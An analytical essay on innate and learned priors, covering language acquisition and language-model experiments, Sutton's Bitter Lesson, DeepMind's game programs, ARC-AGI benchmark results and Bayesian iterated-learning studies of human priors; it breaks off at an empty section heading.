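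Everyone in this debate can accept that children have a bias, since no learner can generalise without one. But a bias can be innate without being specific to language. For example, human memory fades with time, which makes it harder to connect words that are far apart. The same limit affects how people follow a piece of music or a set of directions.

A bias can also be specific to language without being innate. From an hour of conversation, Perfors and colleagues' model inferred that English has phrases, long before it had enough data to settle the details of the grammar. A child who learned this so early could use it to learn particular rules, and an observer might easily mistake it for innate knowledge.

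### The argument over language models

Large language models are good evidence against the strongest form of nativism. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) argues that these models have learned to represent syntax and meaning, and that this undermines strong claims for innateness. Piantadosi went further in the 2023 preprint, writing that the models' success "undermines virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" made by linguists in Chomsky's tradition.

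The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about what a child can learn from the speech a child hears. The models do refute a different claim, that no learner could acquire a grammar without innate restrictions on possible grammars. But Kodner, Payne and Heinz reply in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that people learn from several orders of magnitude less data, which they call "the central mystery of language learning". *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2022) put the ratio at roughly a thousand. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) reports that it has since grown to about a million, comparing the tens of trillions of words used to train a modern model with the tens of millions that a child hears.

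Researchers have tried to close this gap by training small models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words, and since 2023 they have competed to do so in the BabyLM challenge. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the results. The usual test presents two sentences, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike", and a model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 such pairs, the best model trained on 100 million words scored 86%, a little below what individual people score.

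Models do worse on the constructions that linguists cite in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. A version of GPT-2 trained on 50 million words, about what a child hears by the age of five, scored 69% on a benchmark of these constructions and did barely better than chance on questions. Yedetore and colleagues trained two networks on 9.6 million words from conversations with children, then tested how they turned statements into questions. One network favoured the main-clause rule in only 26% of cases, and the other in only 15%. Perfors and colleagues' learner did much better with the same kind of speech, although it had a different task. This suggests that the speech contains evidence that sentences are built from phrases, but these networks lack a bias that would let them use it.

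Bazin and colleagues conclude that such models neither refute nor confirm the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. If a network learned grammar as well as a child does from the amount of speech a child hears, that would prove that a learner with only general biases can do so. A network's failure shows only that its own biases are not enough, since another general learner might succeed.

The comparison with children is also inexact. Most of the models went through their data between three and ten times, and the winning entry in the second BabyLM challenge trained on a mixture that was only about 10% speech to children. Small GPT-2 models scored 61% on BLiMP whether they had trained on conversations with children or on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take the equal scores as a sign that networks learn differently from children, but they also mention that the two kinds of text may be equally informative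 about grammar.

In *The successes and failures of artificial neural networks*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers (2026) argues that the differences between networks and children support the idea of innate linguistic priors. Besides the mismatch in training data, he gives three reasons to think that networks lack human biases. Children who hear only a degraded language create a well-structured one, while networks do not. People learn language best during a critical period early in life, but networks have no such period unless researchers add one. Unlike people, networks also learn "impossible" languages about as easily as real ones.

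When children create a new language, they add structure that was missing from what they heard. This is good evidence that they contribute something of their own, but it does not show that the contribution is specific to language. A critical period is weaker evidence for a linguistic prior, because a limit on when children can learn need not involve any information about grammar. The claim about impossible languages is easier to test.

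### Impossible languages

*No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) explains that an impossible language, as the linguist Andrea Moro uses the term, has rules that depend on a word's position in the sequence. For example, a rule might put "not" after the third word of every sentence. Chomsky and others have argued that language models cannot explain human language because they learn such rules as readily as the rules of real languages.

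Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained small GPT-2 models, with 124 million weights, on the BabyLM text and altered versions. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words, and others had agreement rules that required counting. The models learned the possible languages more efficiently, reaching a lower perplexity in fewer training steps.

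Critics object to the languages that produced the largest differences. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues point out in *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) that models did worst when the words of each sentence were in random order, which leaves no grammar to learn. Random order also makes text harder for any learner to predict. Ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders, so shuffling them can add as much as 22 bits of uncertainty per sentence. Reversing a sentence adds none because the change can be undone, so an ideal predictor would do equally well on both versions. The differences were small for altered languages with more structure, and Bowers and Mitchell note in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that the models learned several of these almost as easily as English.

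However, reversed English is a poor test of a preference for phrases. Reversing the order of the symbols in every rule of a hierarchical English grammar produces a grammar for backward English with the same number of rules. The reversed grammar gives each reversed sentence the same probability as the original, so a learner like the one Perfors and colleagues designed should find the two languages equally easy to learn.

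*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reports that the loss of GPT-2 models was up to 2.25 times as high on reversed sentences as on normal ones. Wang and Ma also tested a rule much closer to Moro's definition, which places a negation according to whether the number of words is odd or even. The models learned this rule almost as easily as English on the BabyLM text, though they did clearly worse on a smaller set of simple sentences. The evidence is weak because Wang and Ma trained only one model per condition, but it gives little support to the idea that GPT-2 shares a human preference for phrases.

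Results from other languages are mixed too. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues found in *Anything Goes?* (2025) that models mostly learned a real language more easily than altered versions of it, but that some real languages were harder for the models than altered versions of other languages. Ziv and colleagues found in a 2026 study that in most cases models did not separate real languages from impossible ones.

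People can also learn impossible rules. In a 2003 experiment, Musso and colleagues taught volunteers rules from real Italian and from an impossible variant. Futrell and Mahowald emphasise in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that the volunteers learned both at a similar rate and with similar accuracy. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment for its brain scans, in which a network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules. Both descriptions may be right, since a person could solve an impossible rule as a puzzle without using the brain's language system. If so, success at learning a rule is a poor way to tell people from models, and any restriction on grammars applies to one brain system, not to everything a person can learn.

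Kallini and Potts propose a more useful way to run these experiments in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025). To discover which biases matter, they would adjust the networks' design until the networks got better at separating possible from impossible languages. This requires independent evidence about which languages people cannot learn. They suggest that models might one day supply some of that evidence, but that would risk circular reasoning.

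### A bias towards nearby words

People and language models may share a bias toward languages in which nearby words are the most informative, a property called information locality. Someya and colleagues found in 2025 that models learned languages less well when the last few symbols gave less information about the next one, even if the languages were equally predictable overall.

McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, tested locality more strictly with artificial languages of six symbols. In the simplest, a program generates two streams of symbols, each with its own patterns, and alternates between them. The previous symbol always comes from the other stream, so it gives no information about the next one, but the symbol two places before the next one does. With more streams, the useful information is further back. For comparison,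 the program also writes the same streams one after another, which keeps related symbols together.

GPT-2 models trained on about 80 million symbols learned every language almost perfectly, with a final loss within 1% of the lowest possible. They took longer to learn when the streams alternated, and the delay grew with the number of streams. A model that fills in gaps in a text instead of predicting the next symbol did not have this delay. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from having to process a sequence in order, as people also do.

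A bias that delays learning without changing the result is more like a low prior probability than a restriction. Futrell and Mahowald similarly conclude that language models in general count against the view that innate biases must be "narrowly linguistic and categorically hard", but not against innate biases themselves. Locality fits well as a softer, more general bias. But it concerns distance in a string of words, so it cannot replace a preference for phrases. The main-clause rule sometimes requires a speaker to connect words that are far apart and ignore a closer candidate.

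### A prior with no language in it

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich tried to build a suitable prior without using any linguistic knowledge. Their network is a prior-data fitted network, so it learned to make predictions from artificial data sets, and its weights stay fixed when it is applied to a real language. McCoy and Griffiths had taken a similar approach with formal languages, but the sequences in the new prior have no grammar of any kind.

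Each training sequence comes from its own randomly generated system of 8 to 32 connected quantities. When a quantity changes, its new value depends on the values of a few others, plus some noise. The formulas for these changes are also random and include straight lines, waves, decision trees and small neural networks. Some quantities change at every step and others only at every second, fourth or eighth step, or even less often, which creates patterns that span long stretches of the sequence. The program rounds eight of the quantities to 0 or 1 and combines them into a byte, the unit in which computers store text.

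The network trained on 150 billion of these bytes. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then gave it Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Without any information, predicting a byte takes 8 bits. After the network had read a million bytes, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. Part of the difference between languages comes from how computers store text, since an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three. A million bytes is about 200,000 English words, far less than a child hears, but the network's predictions were worse than those of ordinary language models trained on trillions of words.

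This is evidence that a prior can help a learner with language without being specific to language. The same network compressed computer code to 1.54 bits per byte, against 1.82 for the best of three standard compression methods, and it beat all three on music, proteins, DNA, molecules and recorded speech. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich report no such comparison for Wikipedia text, so it is hard to judge how close a standard compressor would have come to the network's result on language.

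The prior also contains some information about language, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose its settings according to how well the resulting networks predicted real languages. Predicting bytes also doesn't show that the network has learned grammar, since it could save many bits by learning common words and spellings. Nobody has yet tested this network on yes-no questions.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich describe the child's hypothesis space as the region of possible symbol systems that human languages occupy, which is close to Chomsky's view. Their own prior is much broader because the added noise gives every finite sequence of bytes some probability, so it excludes no language, not even the impossible ones.

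## Whether AI systems need knowledge built in, and how to count pretraining

Psychologists have to find out what a child starts with, but engineers can choose how much to build into a machine. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich built in very little and let their network learn from random systems that contained no grammar. Marcus and Chollet want engineers to build in knowledge of things like objects and space. Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers have tried this for 70 years and that it does not work in the long run.

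### Sutton's case against hand-built knowledge

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. His essay covers four fields. In chess, many researchers tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn their own detectors have replaced the detectors for edges and simple shapes that researchers used to design.

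Sutton attributes this to computing getting steadily cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if computing power were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge look like almost the only way to improve a program. A few years later far more computing power is available, and search and learning, the two methods that can use it, overtake the rest.

Falling computing prices alone would not produce this result. Suppose hand-written knowledge lets a program reach a given level with a tenth of the computation, and that computing power per dollar doubles every two years. A team without that knowledge could afford ten times as much computation in about seven years, but by then the team with it could too, and should still be ahead. Sutton's argument therefore also depends on his claim that hand-built knowledge stops helping, or gets in the way, as computation grows. He gives two reasons for this. Writing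 knowledge takes time away from work on general methods, and the added knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale up. His examples fit the claim, but he chose them himself and gives no figures.

Sutton wants researchers to build in only the methods for making discoveries, and to leave out knowledge of such things as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. Eight months after Sutton published this view, Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that general AI systems should "hard-code as fundamental priors" the principles of core knowledge. Chollet's list of the core knowledge that ARC puzzles require includes all four of Sutton's examples. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, so the two agree that it is useful to a learner but disagree about whether people should write it.

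### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's game-playing programs are a good test because each one dropped something its predecessor had relied on. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate human players from about 30 million positions in their games. Its designers also gave it features that Go players care about, such as whether a group of stones can escape capture. AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone and received only the positions of the stones. It still used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, which let its designers turn each position into eight training examples.

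*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which did not use these symmetries. The same program could then learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess), where pawns move only forwards. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out what position would follow each move it considers. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2019, replaces this use of the rules with learned predictions of what matters about future positions, such as who is likely to win.

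| Program | What the designers supplied | What they had dropped |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Human games, features of the board, symmetries, rules, tree search, convolution | |
| AlphaGo Zero | Symmetries, rules, tree search, convolution | Human games, features of the board |
| AlphaZero | Rules, tree search, convolution | Symmetries |
| MuZero | Legal moves in the current position, results of games, tree search, convolution | Rules for looking ahead |

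The results mostly support Sutton. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program that evaluated positions with features designed by experts. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, by 90 games to eight. In Go it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, so giving up the symmetries did no obvious harm. However, DeepMind trained its best version of AlphaGo Zero for much longer, and Silver and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with that much training.

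AlphaZero uses tree search, one of the general methods Sutton recommends, but its convolutional network builds in an assumption about space. Silver and colleagues explain that this assumption suits Go, whose rules are the same all over the board, better than chess, where a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting row. AlphaZero still won at chess, which suggests that an imperfect assumption can be good enough when a system has enough training to work around it.

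AlphaZero and MuZero were trained on enormous amounts of play. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 processors to generate games, and a single one would have needed more than two years. For its main Atari results, MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. The professional player in Lake and colleagues' Frostbite comparison had practised for about two hours. A computer can generate this much experience only if it can simulate the task efficiently and score the results. Board games and Atari games meet both conditions, but many of a household robot's tasks meet neither.

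The knowledge from all this practice was also narrow. DeepMind used a general design but trained a separate network for each board game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Convolution against transformers

All of these programs used convolution, and Sutton mentions that vision researchers still used it in 2019. The next year, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tried to do without most of it. They cut each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, typically 196 of them, and gave them to a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The network processes each square with the same weights, as convolution does, but before training it has no information about which squares are neighbours.

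Which design was more accurate depended on the amount of training data. When both kinds of network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled pictures, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on 9 million pictures from a Google collection of 300 million, a transformer still did much worse than a comparable convolutional network, but with 90 million it did better. With all 300 million, the best transformer reached 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet's test, against 87.5% for the best convolutional network, and took about a quarter of the computation to train.

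Two later results make this a less clear example of the bitter lesson than it seems. In the first, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained much the same transformer on ImageNet alone and raised its accuracy from about 78% to about 82%, largely by adding cropped, distorted and blended copies of the pictures. The engineers had to choose distortions that leave a cat recognizable as a cat, so they had moved some of their knowledge from the network's structure into its training data, where it is easier to overlook.

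In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion pictures. The networks reached 90.4% on ImageNet, matching transformers that had used similar amounts of computation. With this much data, the convolutional assumption was no longer much of an advantage, but it did no harm. That supports Sutton's claim that learning can replace built-in knowledge, but not his stronger claim that such knowledge holds progress back, at least when the knowledge is roughly true and takes three lines of code.

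### What familiar cues are worth to people

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on prior knowledge when they play a new game. They designed a game in which players had to climb ladders, avoid spikes and enemies, fetch a key and reach a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout, rewards and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version without instructions.

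| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (enemies look like coins, the ladder like fire) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with empty space above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
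| Plain blocks, hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues masked at once | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Things still fell downwards and the left arrow still moved the figure left, so some of what these players already knew was still useful.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement-learning program, on a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish the small game with its normal pictures and about 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. The program needed about 4 million with either set of pictures. It slowed down only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, and then it took nearly twice as long. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to convolution, which makes a network treat similar patches of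 a picture similarly.

The comparison shows that the changes did not make the game harder for every learner. Even with unfamiliar pictures, people were still about 600 times faster than the program. Some of that lead must come from knowledge the researchers had not masked and some from better ways of learning, but the experiment cannot show how much comes from each.

Dubey and colleagues suggest that the knowledge children acquire earliest matters most. Infants expect separate objects by about two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise particular kinds of object much later. The order of importance in the game was similar, but hiding which things were objects slowed players by almost the same amount as removing similarity, so the ranking of these two depends on the number of deaths. Most of this knowledge is not innate, since people have to learn things like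 what a key is for.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much.

The experiment shows only that a fast learner needs prior knowledge, although people sometimes use it to argue for hand-coding. Dubey and colleagues mention two ways of supplying that knowledge: engineers could write it in, or they could find mechanisms for "condensing experience into reusable knowledge". Pretraining is one such mechanism.

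### Puzzles that need only core knowledge

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that everyone would start with the same useful knowledge. Each of the original 1,000 puzzles has its own rule, and he kept 200 of them private so that nobody could write the answers into a program. In 2019 he thought no existing machine-learning method could make progress on the puzzles. He proposed that engineers write a programming language whose basic operations, such as finding, counting and reflecting objects, express core knowledge. A solver would then search that language for a short program that fits a puzzle's examples.

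Progress was slow at first. The record on the original puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest (ARC Prize, 2024). Chollet and colleagues report that the 2025 winner scored 24% on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

Entries to ARC-AGI-2 get their knowledge from different places, so they are useful for comparing Sutton's approach with Chollet's. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built something close to Chollet's original proposal. Their system has no neural network and searches for short programs, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, instead used an open language model with 176 billion weights, which writes and tests its own programs.

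| System | Main source of its knowledge | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Case and Danger's program | Core knowledge written by hand | 13.33% (public evaluation) |
| A network with 76 million weights | Training from scratch | 35.69% (public leaderboard) |
| Frieder's system | A pretrained language model | 87.22% (public leaderboard) |

The systems were tested on different sets of puzzles and used very different amounts of computation, so the exact differences between their scores mean little. Their ranking is what Sutton would have predicted. Case and Danger's hand-written program needed the least computation, only 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. When they combined it with the neural network that had won in 2025, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger do not recommend going back to hand-written systems alone.

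A network trained from scratch can still have built-in assumptions. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a small network that uses no outside data and learns from each puzzle as it is presented. It scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Its structure treats rotated, reflected and recoloured grids alike, so its designers had built in some of the symmetries that Sutton says to leave out.

### The 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3

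ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The news site The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. By September a model had nearly solved it.

| Date | Model | Standard software | Software that keeps the model's reasoning |
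|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal. The two columns differ in the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not why it had made those moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed old messages instead of dropping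 them, the score in its own test rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol now finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The model had the same weights, and therefore the same pretrained knowledge, in both conditions. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore reflect poor memory for the game in progress rather than a lack of core knowledge. People remember their plan from one move to the next, and the test relies on this ability even though Chollet's list of required priors omits it. Still, the software explains only part of the year's progress. With the standard software throughout, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

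GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. In 2019, Chollet had wanted engineers to design this kind of language by hand, which he considered critical to progress.

### Prior knowledge or experience

Pretraining is prior knowledge under the definitions in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, which follow Chollet's, because it ends before the first game begins. But if we start from the network's random initial weights, everything it learns in pretraining is experience. The right starting point depends on the question, and both descriptions are correct, just as Beta(9, 3) was one learner's posterior after ten coin tosses and its prior for the eleventh.

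Whether engineers have to build core knowledge into a machine should be judged from its initial random weights, so pretraining counts as learning. Language models have acquired whatever ARC requires without anyone having to code the four core systems by hand. Companies reveal little about how they train their models, and OpenAI may well have had its models practise on similar games, but that would still be learning. Frieder's system is easier to inspect, and it scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard without training its weights on the test games. It learned each game by testing guesses in short bursts of moves and writing the confirmed rules in files. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices together, some of which certainly contain human knowledge about how to solve problems. Chollet's claim that general systems *should* have hard-coded core knowledge is now hard to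 defend, though such knowledge could still be useful.

If we want to measure how efficiently a model learns a game, we have to count its experience from the start of the game, and pretraining then gives it a huge head start. Chollet writes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes "should not be benchmarked using such a test". Taken literally, this rule disqualifies every large language model, since they all know far more than the core knowledge the test assumes.

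ARC Prize could reply that most of this knowledge is irrelevant. A model that knows the kings of France has no advantage in a game without words or recognisable pictures. Chollet worried mainly about knowledge of the task at hand, and nobody can know the rules of a hidden game in advance. But a model may have read thousands of descriptions of puzzle games, as well as a great deal about ARC itself, and it can write programs. Chollet also wanted a test that nobody could practise for, and the 25 public games show developers what to practise. Keeping the other games hidden prevents a model from memorising solutions, but not from getting better at games of this type. (The people in the comparison have presumably played video games as well, though not as many as a company can generate.)

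If a model gained skill at exploring unfamiliar games from all this, Chollet would class that skill as a meta-learning prior, which his test is meant to reward. Whether his rule excludes a model therefore depends on how much of its advantage is knowledge and how much is a way of learning, and the two are hard to separate. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues concluded that the reasoning of leading models was still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that it worked where training had covered the subject. GPT-6 Astra's performance on hidden games is hard to reconcile with a narrow reading of this claim, because the model had to learn each game's rules by playing. On a broader reading, coverage could include practice at learning games, but that would make the claim difficult to test.

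Counting pretraining as experience instead of as priors would not improve a model's score under Chollet's formula, which divides by the sum of the two. If the model absorbs every relevant fact the first time it meets it, the sum is the same either way. If it needs to meet facts repeatedly, counting pretraining as experience makes the sum larger, because the formula counts the same information each time the model fails to absorb it. The ARC-AGI-3 comparison with people is more favourable to the model. It counts the actions taken in the game and leaves out both the model's pretraining and the person's lifetime of learning.

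### Pretraining and evolution

One could defend this way of counting by comparing pretraining with evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection have shaped a baby's brain, and pretraining might do the same job for a network. If so, it is unfair to compare the trillions of words a model is trained on with the tens of millions a child hears, because that comparison leaves out what the child inherited through evolution.

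Evolution and pretraining both leave a learner better prepared for tasks it has not met, but they differ greatly in how much information they can pass on. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most two bits, so it can hold no more than 750 megabytes, and that has to cover the rest of the body as well as the brain. Frieder's model has 176 billion weights. Even at three bits each, they would fill 66 gigabytes, nearly 90 times as much.

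Evolution can also adapt only to conditions that stay the same for a very long time, as Chollet pointed out. It could prepare people for solid objects, but not for chess openings or programming languages. Pretraining can record anything that helps to predict the next word, including facts that were new last year. In this respect, it resembles education at least as much as evolution.

Evolution and pretraining also work differently. Animals do not genetically inherit what their parents learned. Selection favours genes that build brains that perform well after growing and learning. This is closer to McCoy and Griffiths's "prior-training", which judges initial weights by how well a network performs after further training. Engineers spent decades trying out network designs and keeping the ones that learned well, and that process is arguably a better counterpart to evolution than pretraining is.

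The biggest difference is in the data. Language models learn from text written by people who already had whatever core knowledge humans are born with. These people take for granted that a cup stays in the cupboard when the door is shut, and their writing reflects this. A model that picks this up from text is learning from minds already shaped by evolution, which a four-month-old can't do. An engineer can use that knowledge regardless of its source, but a psychologist who wants to know whether infants could learn about objects from what they see will get better evidence from networks trained on children's video, which so far have been much less successful.

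## Measuring the prior of a person or a language model

A person has expectations before hearing a question, and a language model has them before reading a prompt, whether or not pretraining counts as experience. Researchers want to describe these expectations as a prior distribution. They cannot observe one directly, so they look for a distribution that would lead to the learner's answers under Bayes' rule. It is hard to tell whether the learner uses anything like that distribution or whether it merely fits the answers.

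### Lifespans, films and pharaohs

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how long a man of 39 will live, or how much a film that has taken $10 million so far will take in total. Each student answered one question about each of five quantities. For the prior, the researchers used real distributions from public records, including the takings of 5,302 films. For the likelihood, they assumed that one is equally likely to meet a man at any point in his life, so if he lives for T years, the probability of meeting him at a particular age is proportional to 1/T.

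The best guess, which they took to be the median of the posterior, depends on the shape of the prior. Lifespans roughly follow a normal curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. The best guess for any young man is therefore about 75, and for a man of 75 it is a few years more. Film takings follow a power law, in which the probability of a total T is proportional to T^(−γ), so most films earn little and a few earn enormous amounts. For a film that has taken t so far, the best guess is

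2^(1/γ) × t.

For real film takings, the multiplier is about 1.5, so a film that has taken $40 million so far should reach about $60 million. The same rule would give absurd predictions for lifespans, such as a ten-year-old dying at 15 and a 75-year-old living to 112.

The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the Bayesian predictions for lifespans, the takings and running times of films, the lengths of poems, and the terms of US representatives. The students must have learned these distributions, since knowledge of things like film takings can't be innate.

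The students' guesses about the reigns of pharaohs had the right pattern but were too high. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another 35 students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, and the median answer was 30 years. With a prior of the right shape and that median, the model predicts a total reign about 12 years longer than the pharaoh has already ruled, compared with about six and a half years longer with the historical distribution. The predictions based on the students' median closely matched the original guesses.

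### A crowd or an individual

Each student gave only one answer per quantity, so the model matched the group's answers but not necessarily any individual's. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, showed that a much simpler account could produce the same medians. In their account, each person remembers just two examples, such as relatives who died at 70 and 89, and answers with the smallest one that is still possible. Asked about a man of 50, this person says 70. If neither example is possible, the person adds a fixed percentage to the number in the question. People remember different examples, so the group's answers reflect the whole distribution even though no individual knows it.

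Testing this account requires many answers from each person. One way to get them is iterated learning, in which each learner infers a hypothesis from the previous learner's data, then produces data for the next. Researchers first used it to model how languages change over generations. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if all the learners are Bayesians with the same prior.

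### A chain of learners

Suppose there are two possible languages, and every learner gives language 1 a prior probability of 0.8 and language 2 a prior probability of 0.2. Each utterance is either "a" or "b". Speakers of language 1 say "a" with probability 0.9, and speakers of language 2 say "a" with probability 0.3. Each learner hears one utterance, calculates the posterior, and samples a language from it, so the chance of picking each language equals its posterior probability.

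However the chain begins, the probability that a learner speaks language 1 settles at 0.8. If the first learner speaks language 2, the second has a 53% chance of speaking language 1, the third 71% and the fourth 77%. The chain stops at 0.8 because the prior reproduces itself. When 80% of learners speak language 1, the next learner hears "a" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The posterior probability of language 1 is 0.72/0.78 after "a" and 0.08/0.22 after "b", so the share of learners who choose it is

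0.78 × (0.72/0.78) + 0.22 × (0.08/0.22) = 0.8.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that this holds for any set of hypotheses, as long as the chain can move between them. A researcher can therefore estimate the learners' prior by running a chain for long enough and recording its output.

The result changes if learners always choose the most probable language. They then pick language 1 after "a" and language 2 after "b". Speakers of language 1 fail to pass it on 10% of the time, and speakers of language 2 fail 30% of the time, so the chain settles at 0.75 for language 1 and 0.25 for language 2. It would settle there for any prior probability of language 1 between 0.25 and 0.875, because learners with any prior in that range make the same choices. A researcher who assumed the learners were sampling would report a prior of 0.75, when the real one might be 0.3.

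### Iterated learning within one person

Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, ran each chain within a single person. Each of 35 participants answered 20 questions about each of eight quantities, most of them from the 2006 study. A computer chose each new number at random between zero and the person's last answer about that quantity. Someone who predicted total takings of $60 million might next hear about a film that had taken $22 million so far.

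The two rival accounts predict different answers. A person who remembers only two examples should soon get stuck, giving the smaller example every time once the number in the question falls below it. In simulations, at least 94% of these simulated people were stuck after ten questions for five of the six quantities, and 77% were stuck for film takings. A Bayesian who samples from the posterior should instead keep giving varied answers, and their distribution should approach the prior.

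The starting numbers stopped affecting people's answers after at most four questions. In the last ten answers, the Bayesian model was closer to the data than the two-example account for four of the six quantities that Lewandowsky and colleagues could check against real distributions. Its advantage was large for film takings and pharaohs' reigns, while the two-example account was slightly closer for poem lengths and lifespans. This is good evidence that people know more than two examples, but it does not rule out every other shortcut.

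The method also assumes that people sample from their posteriors. Suppose someone instead always gave the best guess for a film, which is 1.5 times its takings so far. In a typical round, the computer's random choice would reduce the figure by more than the multiplication increased it, and after ten rounds the prediction would typically be below 1% of the first one. A researcher might then conclude that this person expected films to earn almost nothing.

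### What behaviour can reveal

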